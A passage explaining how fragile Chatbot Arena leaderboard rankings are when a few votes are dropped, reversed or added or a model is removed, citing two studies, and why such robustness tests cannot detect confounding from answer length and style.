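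Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang, Shen and colleagues dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in the other datasets it never changed. A confidence interval reflects this kind of random variation, so a lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a few votes. Their method can also miss fragile rankings, because votes that seem unimportant individually may matter as a group.

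*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the approach to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, reversing 3 votes, dropping 5 or adding 9 changed the top model. Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to drop 2, so the exact count depends on details of the fit or the search. A stricter test for neighbouring models, which required the lower-ranked one to move ahead by more than the confidence intervals allow, took about 13 times as many changes on average.

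Removing a model had wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in Chatbot Arena and the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank. One moved ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models.

Both studies used Bradley-Terry regressions without style features, so their results don't show how fragile style-controlled ratings are. An operator could measure this, because the formula for a vote's influence works for any column in a logistic regression. The operator could also identify the votes that most affect γ, which matter because a change in γ alters the adjustment to every model. Removing a very verbose model might also change γ, since γ would then be estimated without that model's battles.

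These tests do not detect confounding. Suppose A and B meet in 10,000 battles with answers of equal length, and B wins about 5,174 of them. That gives B its 12-point lead, which is statistically significant because the margin of error is about ±7 points. An analyst would have to drop about 350 of B's wins, or 3.5% of the votes, to erase the lead. Huang, Shen and colleagues call a ranking robust if dropping 1% of the votes does not change it. B's lead therefore passes both tests, but a quality slope of 0.07 is enough to put A ahead.

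A ranking usually fails a vote-dropping test because two models have almost the same rating, so failure isn't evidence of confounding. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed all the battles of the second-placed model in Chatbot Arena, the number of votes that had to be dropped to change the leader rose from 2 to 38.

The tests look for a few votes with unusual influence, but confounding can affect nearly every vote by a small amount. If A's content is slightly worse whenever its answer is as short as B's, no small group of votes causes the error, so the ranking will be just as wrong after an analyst removes any 1% of the votes.
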